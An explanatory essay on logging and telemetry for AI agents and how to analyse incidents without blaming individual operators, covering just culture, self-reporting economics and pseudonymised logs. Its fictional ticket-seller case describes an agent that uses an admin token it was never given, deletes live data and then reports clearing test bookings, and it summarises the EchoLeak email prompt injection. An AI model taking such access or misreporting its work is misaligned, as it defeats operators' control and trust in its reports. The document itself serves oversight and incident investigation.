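# Incident logging and telemetry for deployed AI agents without individual blame

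## What agent logs record and whom they expose

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company database. The software around the model usually keeps a detailed record of those steps, which engineers read to find out why an agent failed. The record also shows what people typed, approved and set up. Incident logging without individual blame is the proposal that organisations study these records across many agents to improve safety, while limiting how the records can be used to judge the people who appear in them. The idea comes from aviation, medicine and software operations.

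Agents differ from other AI systems by degree. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider a system more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to proceed. By this measure, a language model that can book a holiday on the web is more of an agent than an image classifier. Chan and colleagues argue that governing agents requires information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. The information about who uses them creates much of the difficulty.

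### One session in seven lines

A session starts when a person gives an instruction. The model can only produce output, so the surrounding code, called scaffolding, reads that output, runs any tool the model calls, and feeds the result back as input. This loop repeats until the task ends. Before some steps, the scaffolding pauses until a human approves.

Take a small firm that sells theatre tickets. (The case is fictional, though agents have deleted real data too.) An engineer, Ruth Kemp, wants a coding agent to tidy up a test database, a practice copy that holds no real customers. A simplified log of the session looks like this:

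| Line | Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Instruction | r.kemp: clear the old bookings from the test database, then load the new sample data |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | Tool call and result | Log in to test database: failed, password expired |
| 3 | 14:03:05 | Tool call and result | Search project files for credentials: admin token in deploy.env, file last changed by d.abbott |
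| 4 | 14:03:22 | Tool call and result | Log in with admin token: succeeded, with rights to read, write and delete on every database |
| 5 | 14:03:40 | Approval | Command: delete all rows in "bookings". r.kemp chose "yes" after 4 seconds |
| 6 | 14:03:46 | Tool result | 48,210 rows deleted. Server: live |
| 7 | 14:03:58 | Model output | Old test bookings cleared. Loading sample data |

An investigator can use this log to find out which controls failed. A password expired and nobody renewed it. Someone left a token, which works like a password, in an ordinary file, and that token opened every database the firm owns. The command in line 5 did not name the server. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three types, and this session has all of them. The scaffolding let the agent use a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which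 is a system factor. The expired password and the excessive access are contextual factors, meaning conditions in the agent's surroundings. The agent also treated the live database as the test one, which is a "cognitive error". The paper uses that term for observable faults in behaviour and does not claim that agents think as people do.

A manager can identify the engineer who approved the deletion from line 5 alone. It gives Kemp's name, the time of the approval and how long it took, four seconds, which reflects badly on Kemp. Line 3 also names Dan Abbott, who may have been on holiday that day. The log doesn't show why Kemp approved the deletion so quickly. Kemp may have been careless, or the firm may show its engineers so many approval screens that they all click "yes" in four seconds.

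Kemp is the operator here, the person who sets the agent's task, approves its actions or supervises it. Abbott is a developer, a person who builds or configures an agent, its tools or its permissions. The ticket seller is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent in its own work. The provider is the firm that makes the model or the agent product. Usage varies. Chan and colleagues also count whoever trained the model as a developer, and use "deployer" for the entity that operates a system and serves it to users.

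The lost bookings make this an incident, an event in which an agent caused harm or exceeded its authority. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. If Kemp had checked the server's address and refused, this would have been closer to a near miss. The bookings would have survived, though the same token would still have been in the same file. Even then, the event might have counted as an incident, since the agent had arguably exceeded its authority by line 4. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definitions Ezell and colleagues quote, does not define "near miss" for AI. Its closest term is "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

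### Log, trace and telemetry

An activity log records an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and human approvals. The ticket seller's log would hold thousands of sessions. The seven lines above are a trace, the part of the log that follows one task from start to finish. Telemetry is data that running agents send automatically and continuously to a central store, so Kemp's session would arrive there without anyone deciding to report it.

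According to Anthropic's documentation, companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code, can turn on the export of metrics (running counts, such as sessions started), events (a prompt, a tool result, an approval) and traces that link each prompt to everything it set off. Once export is on, the software by default sends metrics every minute and events every five seconds. The optional traces record the wait for a permission decision as a separate timed segment, which is where a figure like Kemp's four seconds would come from.

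Claude Code's default settings make it easier for a manager to identify the user than for an investigator to explain what the agent did. They hide the text of prompts and the details of commands unless the company turns them on, but Anthropic lists the user's email address as "always included when available". With those settings, the ticket seller could see that r.kemp accepted a shell command at 14:03:40, but not what the command was or that the agent had found a token 35 seconds earlier. Claude Code also leaves the model's reasoning out of its response events, and redacts it even when a company exports whole requests and responses. Ezell and colleagues rate written reasoning as useful for diagnosing every type of cause in their scheme, though they warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

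The record can mislead even about who approved a step. Each permission event in Claude Code carries a label for the source of the decision. If Kemp had clicked "yes" on the day, the label would attribute the choice to her. If she had told the agent weeks earlier not to ask again about such commands, the label would read "config", meaning that the software decided automatically from its settings. It would also read "config" if the firm's administrators had imposed the rule on all their engineers. The event does not indicate which setting applied, though anyone weighing Kemp's responsibility against the firm's would need to know. When staff call on Claude in a shared channel, the agent works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to find out who gave it the task.

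Fleet-wide analysis means studying records from many agents or sessions together to find rates and recurring causes. The ticket seller could search a year of sessions for the pattern in lines 2 to 4, a failed login followed by the use of a credential that nobody had supplied. If the search found only Kemp's session, she may have had bad luck. If it found forty sessions by fifteen engineers, the firm would have a problem with its tokens that talking to Kemp could not fix. The analyst would not need names, but would need a stable label for each person to distinguish this from forty sessions by one engineer, which would point to a different problem. The same labels make it easy to rank people. Anthropic suggests grouping exported events from its agent product Cowork by account to track costs per user, and a manager could group approvals in the same way.

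### Anonymity, confidentiality and limits on use

A promise to protect Kemp could mean any of three arrangements, and people often confuse them.

A record is anonymous if nobody, including the analysts, can connect it to Kemp. Agent logs are hard to anonymize. The firm could delete her email address, but her phrasing in line 1, the project's file names and the time of day would remain, and in an office with four engineers a colleague would guess at once. De-identification, which means removing or replacing details that show whom a record concerns, therefore often fails to make the record anonymous. Claude Code gives each installation a random identifier that contains no personal information but normally persists between sessions. Anyone who links it to Kemp once can link it to all her other sessions from that installation. Anonymity also hinders the investigation, because an analyst who does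 not know whose session it was cannot ask her what the approval screen looked like.

Under confidentiality, a trusted person or body called a gatekeeper keeps the individual's identity private, and only the gatekeeper can link a de-identified safety record to a named individual. The analyst can send Kemp a question through the gatekeeper without her manager learning whose session it was. Her confidentiality then depends on the gatekeeper's discretion and on whether anyone can force the gatekeeper to reveal her name.

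Under a limit on use, Kemp's colleagues and even her manager may read line 5 with her name on it, but the firm may not rely on it in a disciplinary hearing or a pay review. This suits a small team, where people would know who was involved even if the log hid her name. It is also the easiest of the arrangements to break without anyone noticing, since the manager cannot forget what the log showed.

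An organisation can combine them. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) passes on advice from two people who built successful aviation reporting systems, one at NASA and one at British Airways. They recommended confidentiality or de-identification for people who report, and keeping the department that analyses reports separate from anyone with the power to discipline. Commercial agent telemetry starts from a different purpose. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* tells administrators that the export includes email addresses whatever they choose about content, and that a companion product provides an audit trail they can use to attribute every session to an individual. These are reasonable features to sell to a security department, but any protection for Kemp would have to come from her employer or the law.

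### Just culture and the blameless review

Under a just culture, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. James Reason of the University of Manchester popularised the term, and GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) turned his 1997 work on safety culture into guidance for aviation. Reason argued that a safe organisation needs to know its own hazards, that where accidents are rare it can learn about them only from minor incidents and near misses, and that staff will describe those only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. His *Human error* (2000) made the case to doctors. Software firms adopted the idea as the blameless review, or "postmortem", a written analysis that looks for the causes of a failure without blaming anyone. In 2012 the engineer John Allspaw described how the online marketplace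 Etsy did it, in a post he later republished as *Learning from Failure at Etsy* on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Google made the practice a tenet of site reliability engineering, its discipline for keeping large online services running, and its *Postmortem Culture* traces the idea to healthcare and avionics.

Reason thought a "no blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that workers know who habitually breaks the rules and lose faith in managers who let them continue. The difficulty is deciding whom to blame, which he illustrates with three versions of a night-time aircraft inspection, two of them borrowed from a safety consultant. In each, a technician misses a crack in the fuselage. The first uses the work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a torch to save effort. The third also uses a torch, but only because the stand is broken,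 there are no strong lights, the shift is short of staff and the plane is about to leave. Although the second and third technicians broke the same rule, Reason blames only the second. In the third case, he holds the company ultimately responsible.

Kemp could be any of these people. If the approval screen showed the word "live" and she did not bother to read it, she looks like the technician out for a stroll. If the screen left the server out, she looks more like the first. Reason recommends a substitution test, which asks whether someone with similar training and experience would probably have acted any differently in the same position. If not, blaming the individual serves no useful purpose. In aviation this is a thought experiment, but a firm with a year of agent telemetry could come closer to running it by checking how long other engineers took over similar approvals and how often they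 refused. To be fair to Kemp, the firm would have to examine all of its engineers this way.

In a blameless review, the firm puts the test aside and asks Kemp for her account. At Etsy, engineers describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood events as they unfolded. Everyone in the room knows who they are, so the protection comes from limiting how their accounts are used, not from anonymity. An agent's log already records what was done and when, and some of the effects, but not what the engineer expected, assumed or understood. Kemp may have thought "bookings" was a table that existed only in the test database, and if so, only she can tell the firm. So even with a full log, the firm still has the old reason to treat her decently.

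In Google's version, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Reason's rule leaves that open, because somebody has to decide whether an act was reckless. Google's assumption works well enough for outages caused by well-meaning engineers, but badly for an operator who sets an agent to steal data. Chan and colleagues expect enforcers to need ways of identifying people who use agents maliciously, and a just culture would not protect such people either.

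Even when no individual is blamed, organisations still have to answer for what happened. The ticket seller let a token with rights over every database sit in a project file, and it still owes its customers their seats. The provider may have to explain why its approval screen left out the server's name. Ezell and colleagues worry about firms that keep incident reports to themselves, because outsiders then cannot check the analysis or hold the firm to account, and the firm has little incentive to share what it finds. A rule written to keep line 5 out of Kemp's personnel file could, if drafted loosely, also keep lines 3 and 4 from a regulator.

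## Arguments for and against keeping blame out of safety records

The main argument for protecting Kemp is practical, since she will keep quiet if talking could get her fired. Suppose an operator discloses a mistake only if the benefit she expects is greater than the chance of a penalty multiplied by the harm it would do her. If the benefit is 1, perhaps the bother she saves once the firm fixes the problem, and the harm is 20, she discloses as long as the chance of a penalty is below 5%. At 4% her expected loss from speaking is 0.8, which is less than she gains, but at 6% it rises to 1.2 and she says nothing.

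The numbers are only illustrative, but the imbalance between them is realistic, because the firm and its customers get most of the benefit of a disclosure while the person who makes it bears the whole penalty. A manager who punished only one person in ten would still receive no reports. Operators act on how likely they think punishment is, so one widely known dismissal can undo a written policy. Some penalties also come from outside management. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* also lists the fears of seeming disloyal to colleagues and of looking stupid for raising a concern about unfamiliar equipment, and an employer can't remove these by issuing a rule.

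### What automatic logging changes

Kemp risks a penalty even if she says nothing, because lines 5 and 6 are in the log, whereas the model assumes that silence is safe. Her decision therefore depends on how much speaking adds to that risk. With the same benefit and penalty, she will speak if it adds less than five percentage points. Suppose the log alone gives her a 60% chance of a penalty. Admitting that she approved the deletion might raise that to 62%, so she would admit it. Admitting that she stopped reading approval screens months ago might raise it to 80%, so she would keep that to herself, though it may be the most useful thing she could tell the firm.

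Near misses are even easier to keep quiet about. If Kemp had refused the command, the log would contain one more refusal among thousands, with no sign that the firm had nearly lost its bookings. Nobody would have investigated, and the original 5% limit would still apply.

People also have some control over whether a log exists at all. An engineer who suspects that her manager studies approval times can pick a tool that records less, or run an agent on her own laptop under a private account. Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes something similar among pilots in New Zealand. After a 1995 crash that killed four people, accident investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, and the surviving pilots faced manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep such recordings from the police and lost. Some then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, and the dispute ended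 in a change to the law. Dekker doesn't say how many pilots did this, but switching to a private account is much easier than tampering with a recorder fitted to an aircraft.

Economists call this kind of behavior avoidance. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, argues that one advantage of schemes that encourage self-reporting is that people who report themselves no longer spend effort on hiding. In the ticket seller's case, self-reporting would also preserve safety records that are lost when work moves to a private laptop.

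### A discount for owning up

The standard economic model of confession gives the blameless approach less support than its advocates might expect, because it still fines people who confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who gain from a harmful act and an authority that can afford to examine only some of them. If the authority examines 10% of them and fines the offenders it finds 20, an offender expects to lose 2. If it then offers a fixed fine of 2 to anyone who confesses, offenders have no reason to refuse, and punishment deters the same people as before. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine those who confess.

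This result supports reducing the penalty for people who report themselves, but not removing it. If the fine were fixed at zero, everyone would report the harm they caused, but nobody would have a reason to avoid causing it. Kaplow and Shavell note that the result applies beyond deliberate harm, to cases where people choose how many precautions to take and then report the accidents that follow. This fairly describes an engineer deciding how closely to read approval screens.

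The discount for confessing should shrink as the chance of detection rises. The authority has to take 18 off a penalty of 20 when that chance is 10%, but only 2 when it is 90%. An agent's log makes commands and approvals likely to be detected, so on this theory Kemp deserves little credit for confessing to line 5. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that drivers who report their own violations may save the police no work, because officers have to be at the roadside anyway. But the log would not have shown that Kemp had stopped reading the screens, so the discount for volunteering that should be close to the whole penalty. The theory therefore supports protecting what people add to the log much more strongly than it supports forgiving what the log already holds.

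Some of the model's assumptions fit an employer badly. The authority in the model wants confessions because they save the cost of investigating, but a firm also wants to limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds this benefit for polluting companies, since those that don't report themselves clean up only if the authority catches them. If Kemp spoke up at 14:05, the ticket seller might restore the bookings before the evening's audience arrived. But she would first have to know that something was wrong, and the agent had just told her that it had cleared the old test bookings. Kaplow and Shavell list not knowing what one has done among the reasons people fail to report.

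People also differ in how likely they are to be caught. Innes (2000) concludes in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* that the best scheme then does not get everyone to confess, but can still help by getting those at high risk of being caught to report. Engineers who work inside the logged system would be in that group. A team that works outside it may report nothing for years, which would be weak evidence that it had nothing to report.

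### Luck and the individual record

The incentive argument would be much weaker if an organization could identify careless people from the log alone. It usually can't, because serious events are rare and no single person has many sessions.

Suppose one session in 1,000 ends in an incident, and a firm has 500 equally careful operators with 200 sessions each. Each operator has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of having no incidents. So about 91 of the 500 will have at least one by luck alone, and about nine of those will have two or more. If the firm reprimands all 91, the reprimands will appear to work, because about 75 of the 91 will have no incidents in their next 200 sessions, just as they would have without the reprimands.

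Together, the same operators produce 100,000 sessions and about 100 incidents. Such a count typically varies at random by about its square root, here 10, and about twice that covers 95% of cases, so the firm knows its overall rate to within roughly 20%. The firm would notice if a new approval screen halved the rate. In Kemp's own record, the same improvement would lower the expected incidents from 0.2 to 0.1, a change too small to detect in 200 sessions.

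Telemetry has an advantage over ordinary incident reports because it also counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a proposal for a national system of reporting harm from AI, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write that the lack of such base rates limits how well reports can be used to estimate the size of a risk.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but often they won't be. One token with too many permissions could cause several deletions in a week. If incidents came in groups of four, the 100 incidents would represent only 25 separate causes, and the firm would know its rate only to within about 40%. The calculation also assumes that every operator runs the same risk. Suppose instead that 50 of the 500 operators are five times as likely as the rest to have an incident in any session. The table gives the expected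 results of three rules for singling people out.

| Rule | Sessions per operator | Riskier operators singled out (of 50) | Ordinary operators singled out (of 450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more incidents | 200 | 32 | 82 |
| Two or more incidents | 200 | 13 | 8 |
| Six or more incidents | 2,000 | 47 | 7 |

If each operator has run 200 sessions, a rule that flags people after one incident mostly flags the wrong ones, and a rule that requires two incidents misses most of the riskier operators. With 2,000 sessions each, the firm can find nearly all the riskier operators and wrongly suspects only a few others. The argument from luck therefore depends on having little data, and it will weaken as people hand more of their work to agents. A firm that still refused to look at individual records at that point would lose safety information.

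It would still need to ask why those 47 people had more incidents. They may do more dangerous work, as an engineer who manages databases has more chances to delete one than a colleague who writes help pages. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives an example from American railways, where contractors had far fewer recorded injuries per death than direct employees did. Contractors may do more hazardous work or be more reluctant to report injuries, and the counts alone can't show which.

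A firm with few serious incidents to study might count minor ones, which are much more common. This works only if both have the same causes. The chapter describes an analysis of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways that casts some doubt on that. Technical faults made up about 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, in which staff themselves undermined safety. Management and organisation made up 30% of the causes of near misses and 54% of the causes of unsafe acts. An analyst who studied only the near misses would have been misled about the causes of the unsafe acts.

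### The case for holding people to account

Some people think a little fear of punishment makes people more careful. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire after mechanics had loaded oxygen generators into its hold, and 110 people died. The editor of *Aviation Week*, whom Dekker quotes, supported the prosecutors and wanted "some fear that not doing one's job correctly could lead to prosecution". Dekker replies that such threats stop people from reporting errors, not from making them. He cites a 50% drop in incident reports after a prosecution of air traffic controllers, and research suggesting that anxiety about punishment distracts people from the task. His reply is convincing for slips, since nobody decides to misread a screen, but weaker where people choose how much care to take. Kemp must at some point have settled into spending four seconds on each approval, and the prospect of a penalty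 might have raised that to ten.

A confidential review that makes next year's customers safer does nothing for the people who bought the tickets, who had no part in any bargain between the firm and its engineers. Dekker concedes part of this objection, writing that stronger protection for those who report can keep information from people who have a rightful claim to it and no wish for revenge, such as patients and their families.

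A firm can also use staff privacy to avoid disclosure. The ticket seller could cite Kemp's privacy to justify publishing nothing, even about the token. Gailmard and colleagues complain that AI companies use trade secrecy to withhold information that regulators need, and staff privacy would be a more sympathetic excuse.

The most serious worry is that nobody will be responsible for anything. *Just Culture*, published by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), strongly states the opposite view, that accidents happen because entire systems fail, "Not because people fail." Taken literally, this means no one is responsible for the token, even though somebody put it in the file and somebody else could have forbidden it.

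Dekker responds by separating accountability from blame. Blame is concerned with who should be punished for what happened. Accountability can also be forward-looking, which means deciding what needs to change and who has to change it. He describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer holding two drugs, both with yellow labels and yellow caps, and gave a patient more of a paralysing agent instead of the drug that reverses it. The patient came to no harm. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and all knew about the danger, but none had spoken out. Punishing him would not have changed the packaging. Under forward-looking accountability, a particular person would have to get the packaging changed, and explain why if it stayed the same.

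Dekker still thinks people should answer for the decisions that skilled work always leaves to them. But the organisation has to make clear which decisions those are, and he calls it unfair to deny people the authority to choose and then hold them to account for the outcome. Kemp had the authority to refuse, but whether she had the information she needed to use it depends on what was on the screen.

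This answers the worry about responsibility well, provided that somebody checks that the assigned work gets done. If the ticket seller's review assigns the token to "the platform team" and the token is still there a year later, the critics will have been right about responsibility.

### Who decides what counts as reckless

Reason's version of just culture depends on telling honest mistakes from gross negligence. Dekker argues that no rule can do this in advance, because blameworthiness is a judgement people make afterwards, not a property of the act. The usual decision aids depend on whether someone knowingly broke a procedure or whether the training was deficient, which are also matters of judgement. The definition of negligence in the GAIN roadmap relies on what a "prudent and reasonable person" would have done. A 2003 European directive protected people who reported aviation incidents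 from state prosecution except in cases of gross negligence, and left the state's own courts to decide which cases met that standard.

Dekker gives the example of a British surgeon whom New Zealand charged with manslaughter after three of his patients died. The deaths could be described as a crime, as a failure to check surgeons who arrive from abroad, or as a failure of the hospital, which had him operating with medical students because it gave him no regular junior staff. Each description leads to a different remedy, so Dekker argues that whoever chooses the description has largely chosen the remedy.

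That can sound like a reason never to judge anyone. An interviewer for AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, objected that he had understood just culture as a more pragmatic idea, which balanced attention to systems with the need to draw lines around acceptable behaviour. Dekker does make a pragmatic proposal, which is to decide beforehand who will draw the line. In some countries, a judge reviews a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead. Others place the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, where he will understand the work, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident and have an interest in blaming a pilot. Professional boards also have the expertise, but may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation.

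Within an organisation, Dekker would have a safety department outside the management line handle incidents and would involve the person's peers in the decision. The ticket seller has good reason to follow this advice, because Kemp's manager may have chosen the agent, set its approval rules and pressed for faster work, which would give him the same conflict of interest as the regulator. Engineers who face the same approval screens every day can better judge whether four seconds was reckless or normal.

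### Shielding people and shielding firms

Very little of the argument for protecting Kemp applies to her employer, and the argument from luck counts against it. One incident in 200 sessions is almost no evidence about Kemp, but the firm has 100,000 sessions, too many for bad luck to explain its overall rate. The firm also decides which tokens exist and how many approvals an engineer has to get through in a day, so a penalty on the firm reaches the people who can change these things. The firm can also compensate the customers, which Kemp probably can't.

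Fear of punishment stops firms, as well as people, from reporting problems. Many of Kaplow and Shavell's examples are companies that report spills or safety violations. A firm that fears its regulator can keep logs for only a week or never turn logging on, which justifies some leniency towards firms that come forward. By the same reasoning, the reduction in penalty should be small where the regulator could have obtained the log anyway.

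Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a legal promise that a qualifying report will not bring specified penalties. It would cover organisations that report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. They would combine it with compulsory reports from the companies that build the models and voluntary ones from users. Such protection varies across the 11 reporting systems they surveyed, most of which are American government schemes. The drug-safety system requires manufacturers to report and protects healthcare providers who report voluntarily. The vaccine system protects manufacturers too, while California's data-breach law gives companies that report no protection.

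Aviation regulators have sometimes protected companies and individuals with the same promise. In 1998, according to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, the US Federal Aviation Administration said that it would not ordinarily use the flight data that airlines routinely collect to take action against "the airlines or pilots". Two years earlier, it had obtained a law that kept voluntarily supplied safety information from the public. The agency argued that the public lost nothing, because the agency would never have received the information without the law. That argument works for a pilot's private account of a mistake, but much less well for telemetry already on a company's servers, because a legislature could require the company to hand it over.

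Protecting individuals can even work against the firm's interests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events as separate instruments, and recommends both. An engineer at the ticket seller who told a regulator about the token would need protection from her employer. If the law had also sealed the firm's logs as safety records, the regulator might have only her account as evidence.

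## Designs that separate safety analysis from personnel records

The ticket seller may be able to learn about its token without giving Kemp's manager evidence against her, depending on what the log holds and who can open each part of it. Researchers have so far paid more attention to what agent logs contain than to who can open them.

### What the log should hold

Chan and colleagues argued for activity logs in 2024 but left the contents fairly open. A firm could keep summaries or samples of an agent's routine work and record everything where the risk was high. They wanted logs partly so that investigators could connect an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. Line 5 makes that connection by recording that Kemp chose "yes".

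Ezell and colleagues went into more detail a year later, working backwards from the possible causes of an incident to the records that would confirm them. They list the training data and feedback, the training method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives in every session) as system factors. Contextual factors cover the task as the user put it, the tools, and the information the agent could reach. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible action or to carry that action out. For example, an investigator would need Kemp's prompt to check whether her instruction was too vague, and the scaffolding's own records to check whether the scaffolding was at fault.

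Ezell and colleagues therefore want the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other code around the model. Suppose the database's reply at line 4 included the live server's name, but the scaffolding cut the name before passing the reply on. An investigator with only the model's log would conclude that the name had never been in the database's reply.

They add information about the system and about its tools, which an activity log may lack. For each, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what firms should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

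| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs, with times, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to published documents, harmless settings | Training details and a log of changes; in severe cases, access to the scaffolding code or the model |
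| Tool information | Name, version, what the tool can do and reach, what it collects about users | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after |

This keeps most of the personal material out of the document that circulates. But the scheme was never meant to protect Kemp from her employer. The ticket seller holds the complete log from the start, and the scheme doesn't stop a manager from opening it. The "anonymised" identifiers would in practice be pseudonyms, with the same weakness as Claude Code's installation identifier.

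An investigation may not need to know who the user was. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not establish from the public advisories why the model would comply. To find out, they say, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and the history of Microsoft's defences. They do not list the user's name, although a real inbox would contain many names.

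*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, examines attacks like this. It calls for a record of the agent's whole trajectory, because an attack can develop over many steps. The record would include the agent's context, meaning everything the model could read at each step, because a malicious instruction may be gone by the time anyone looks. It would also include whatever the agent read from or wrote to its memory, where an attacker can plant something for a later session.

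The scheme by Pustozerova and colleagues distinguishes the autonomy that a design allows from the autonomy an agent actually had during the incident, which they call "effective autonomy". The ticket seller's agent must ask before it deletes anything, so by design a human controls every deletion. If that human approves everything within four seconds, the agent is acting almost alone. They leave open how to document autonomy. Approval times are an obvious measure, but they also measure how attentively each engineer supervises, so the same data would be both safety data and personnel data.

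They also ask for the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, the identity behind each tool call, and the authentication tokens involved. The ticket seller should log a serial number for the admin token instead of the token itself, which would let everyone who could read the log open every database. An investigator could trace the token just as well by its serial number.

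Both lists are proposals. Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak, and Pustozerova and colleagues call their own scheme preliminary.

### What the common format records

Firms can already install software that records agents' activity in a shared format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for telemetry fields so that one company's tools can read another's records. The Cowork export described earlier uses OpenTelemetry. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, OpenTelemetry's older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent.

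OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fills that gap. A span for calling an agent can include the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, the model, the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and the type of any error. The software leaves out prompts and replies unless someone opts in, and the convention warns that they are likely to contain personal information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a similar warning about the search terms an agent uses to retrieve documents.

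As of April 2026, the agent conventions had no field for the human user, and their standard list of operations did not include human approval. The ticket seller would have to add both to reproduce line 5. It could take the fields for a person from two of OpenTelemetry's more general conventions, *User* and *Enduser*. Several agent fields can also identify someone indirectly.

| Field | What it holds | How it could lead to Kemp |
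|---|---|---|
| user.email, user.full_name, user.name, user.id | Address, name, login or account number | Directly |
| user.roles | Roles such as "admin" | If only one person has that role |
| user.hash | A scrambled identifier | By scrambling every name on the staff list and comparing |
| enduser.pseudo.id | A random value for each user | Through one match with a named record |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | A label shared by all messages in a session | Through any system that recorded who opened the session |
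| gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.agent.id | The agent's name and identifier | If each engineer has a personal agent |
| gen_ai.input.messages | The prompts and earlier conversation | By what she wrote, or how |

OpenTelemetry describes user.hash as "anonymized", which overstates the protection hashing gives. Its warning about enduser.pseudo.id is more accurate because it classes even a random value as linkable personal information.

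These conventions are in use but unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Unstable field names are a privacy risk. OpenTelemetry has replaced enduser.role with user.roles, so a filter that removes only the old name would let the new one through.

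### Taking the names out

Chan and colleagues also sketched a way to limit each party's access to the least it needs. They would vary the level of detail, from summary statistics to de-identified records to identifiable ones. They would also vary the number of records, from all of them, to those matching an approved search, to specific records for which the party has given a compelling reason. The ticket seller could combine this proposal with standard data-protection techniques in eight steps.

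Separating safety analysis from personnel records begins with deciding what to collect. The main safety store would hold each step, the tool, the result, the time, the software version and the approval. Prompts and replies would go into a second store with tighter access, because no filter will reliably catch phrases that name a person, such as "ask Ruth about this".

Next, before anything reaches the main store, the firm replaces names with keyed pseudonyms. It feeds Kemp's email address and a secret key into a keyed hash, a function that turns them into a meaningless string such as P-7f3a. The same address and key always produce the same string, so analysts have the stable label they need for each person. An ordinary hash needs no key, so if the firm used one, Kemp's manager could run fifteen staff addresses through it in under a second and see which came out as P-7f3a. The firm also has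 to replace names inside tool results the same way, or line 3 will still show d.abbott.

A gatekeeper then holds the key, as a similar go-between does at airlines. The gatekeeper needs the key and the staff list, but not the traces, to pass an analyst's question to Kemp. In a firm this small, the administrator who runs the logging system can probably see the names before the software replaces them. An outside gatekeeper would therefore be safer, and the administrator would need rules too.

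Access depends on role. Analysts can read the pseudonymous traces, and a smaller group can open prompts for a particular investigation. Managers see only summaries. Engineers can see their own records, so an engineer such as Kemp can correct a mistake before someone bases a conclusion on it.

The summaries need a minimum group size, so the firm leaves out any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people. Otherwise a manager could ask for the average approval time of "everyone in box-office on Wednesday afternoon" and get Kemp's alone.

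The firm also sets retention periods. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that logs kept only for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act could be deleted before anyone notices an attacker who works slowly. The ticket seller might delete prompts after 30 days and keep the pseudonymous steps for a year. It could then destroy the key, so that nobody could work out a name from a pseudonym alone.

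Changing the key more often would protect Kemp better, because nobody could follow P-7f3a from one quarter to the next. But it would also prevent the firm from following operators long enough to identify the riskier ones.

The seventh step is to record every access to the log, including who searched, what they searched for and why. These access records should contain real names. If the manager looks up one pseudonym nine times in the week before Kemp's pay review, somebody outside his department should see it.

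Finally, the firm decides who may order re-identification and on what grounds. Chan and colleagues would require a compelling need, approval from a third-party adjudicator, or both, but they don't define "compelling need". The ticket seller could accept three grounds: someone is still causing damage through the account, the trace suggests deliberate misuse, or a court or regulator has ordered disclosure. It could explicitly exclude performance, pay and redundancy as grounds. It might also require both the head of safety and an engineer chosen by the staff to agree, and give Kemp's manager no right to request re-identification.

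Organisations already use keyed hashes, access logs and minimum group sizes in other fields, and AI companies produce privacy-preserving summaries of how people use their models. The full sequence, applied to an employer's agent logs, is still a proposal. Its weakest point is that copies of the data exist outside the safety store. The database server keeps a log, and the provider and the firm's security department may keep logs too. If the manager can open a copy with Kemp's name on it, the pseudonym in the safety store does not protect her.

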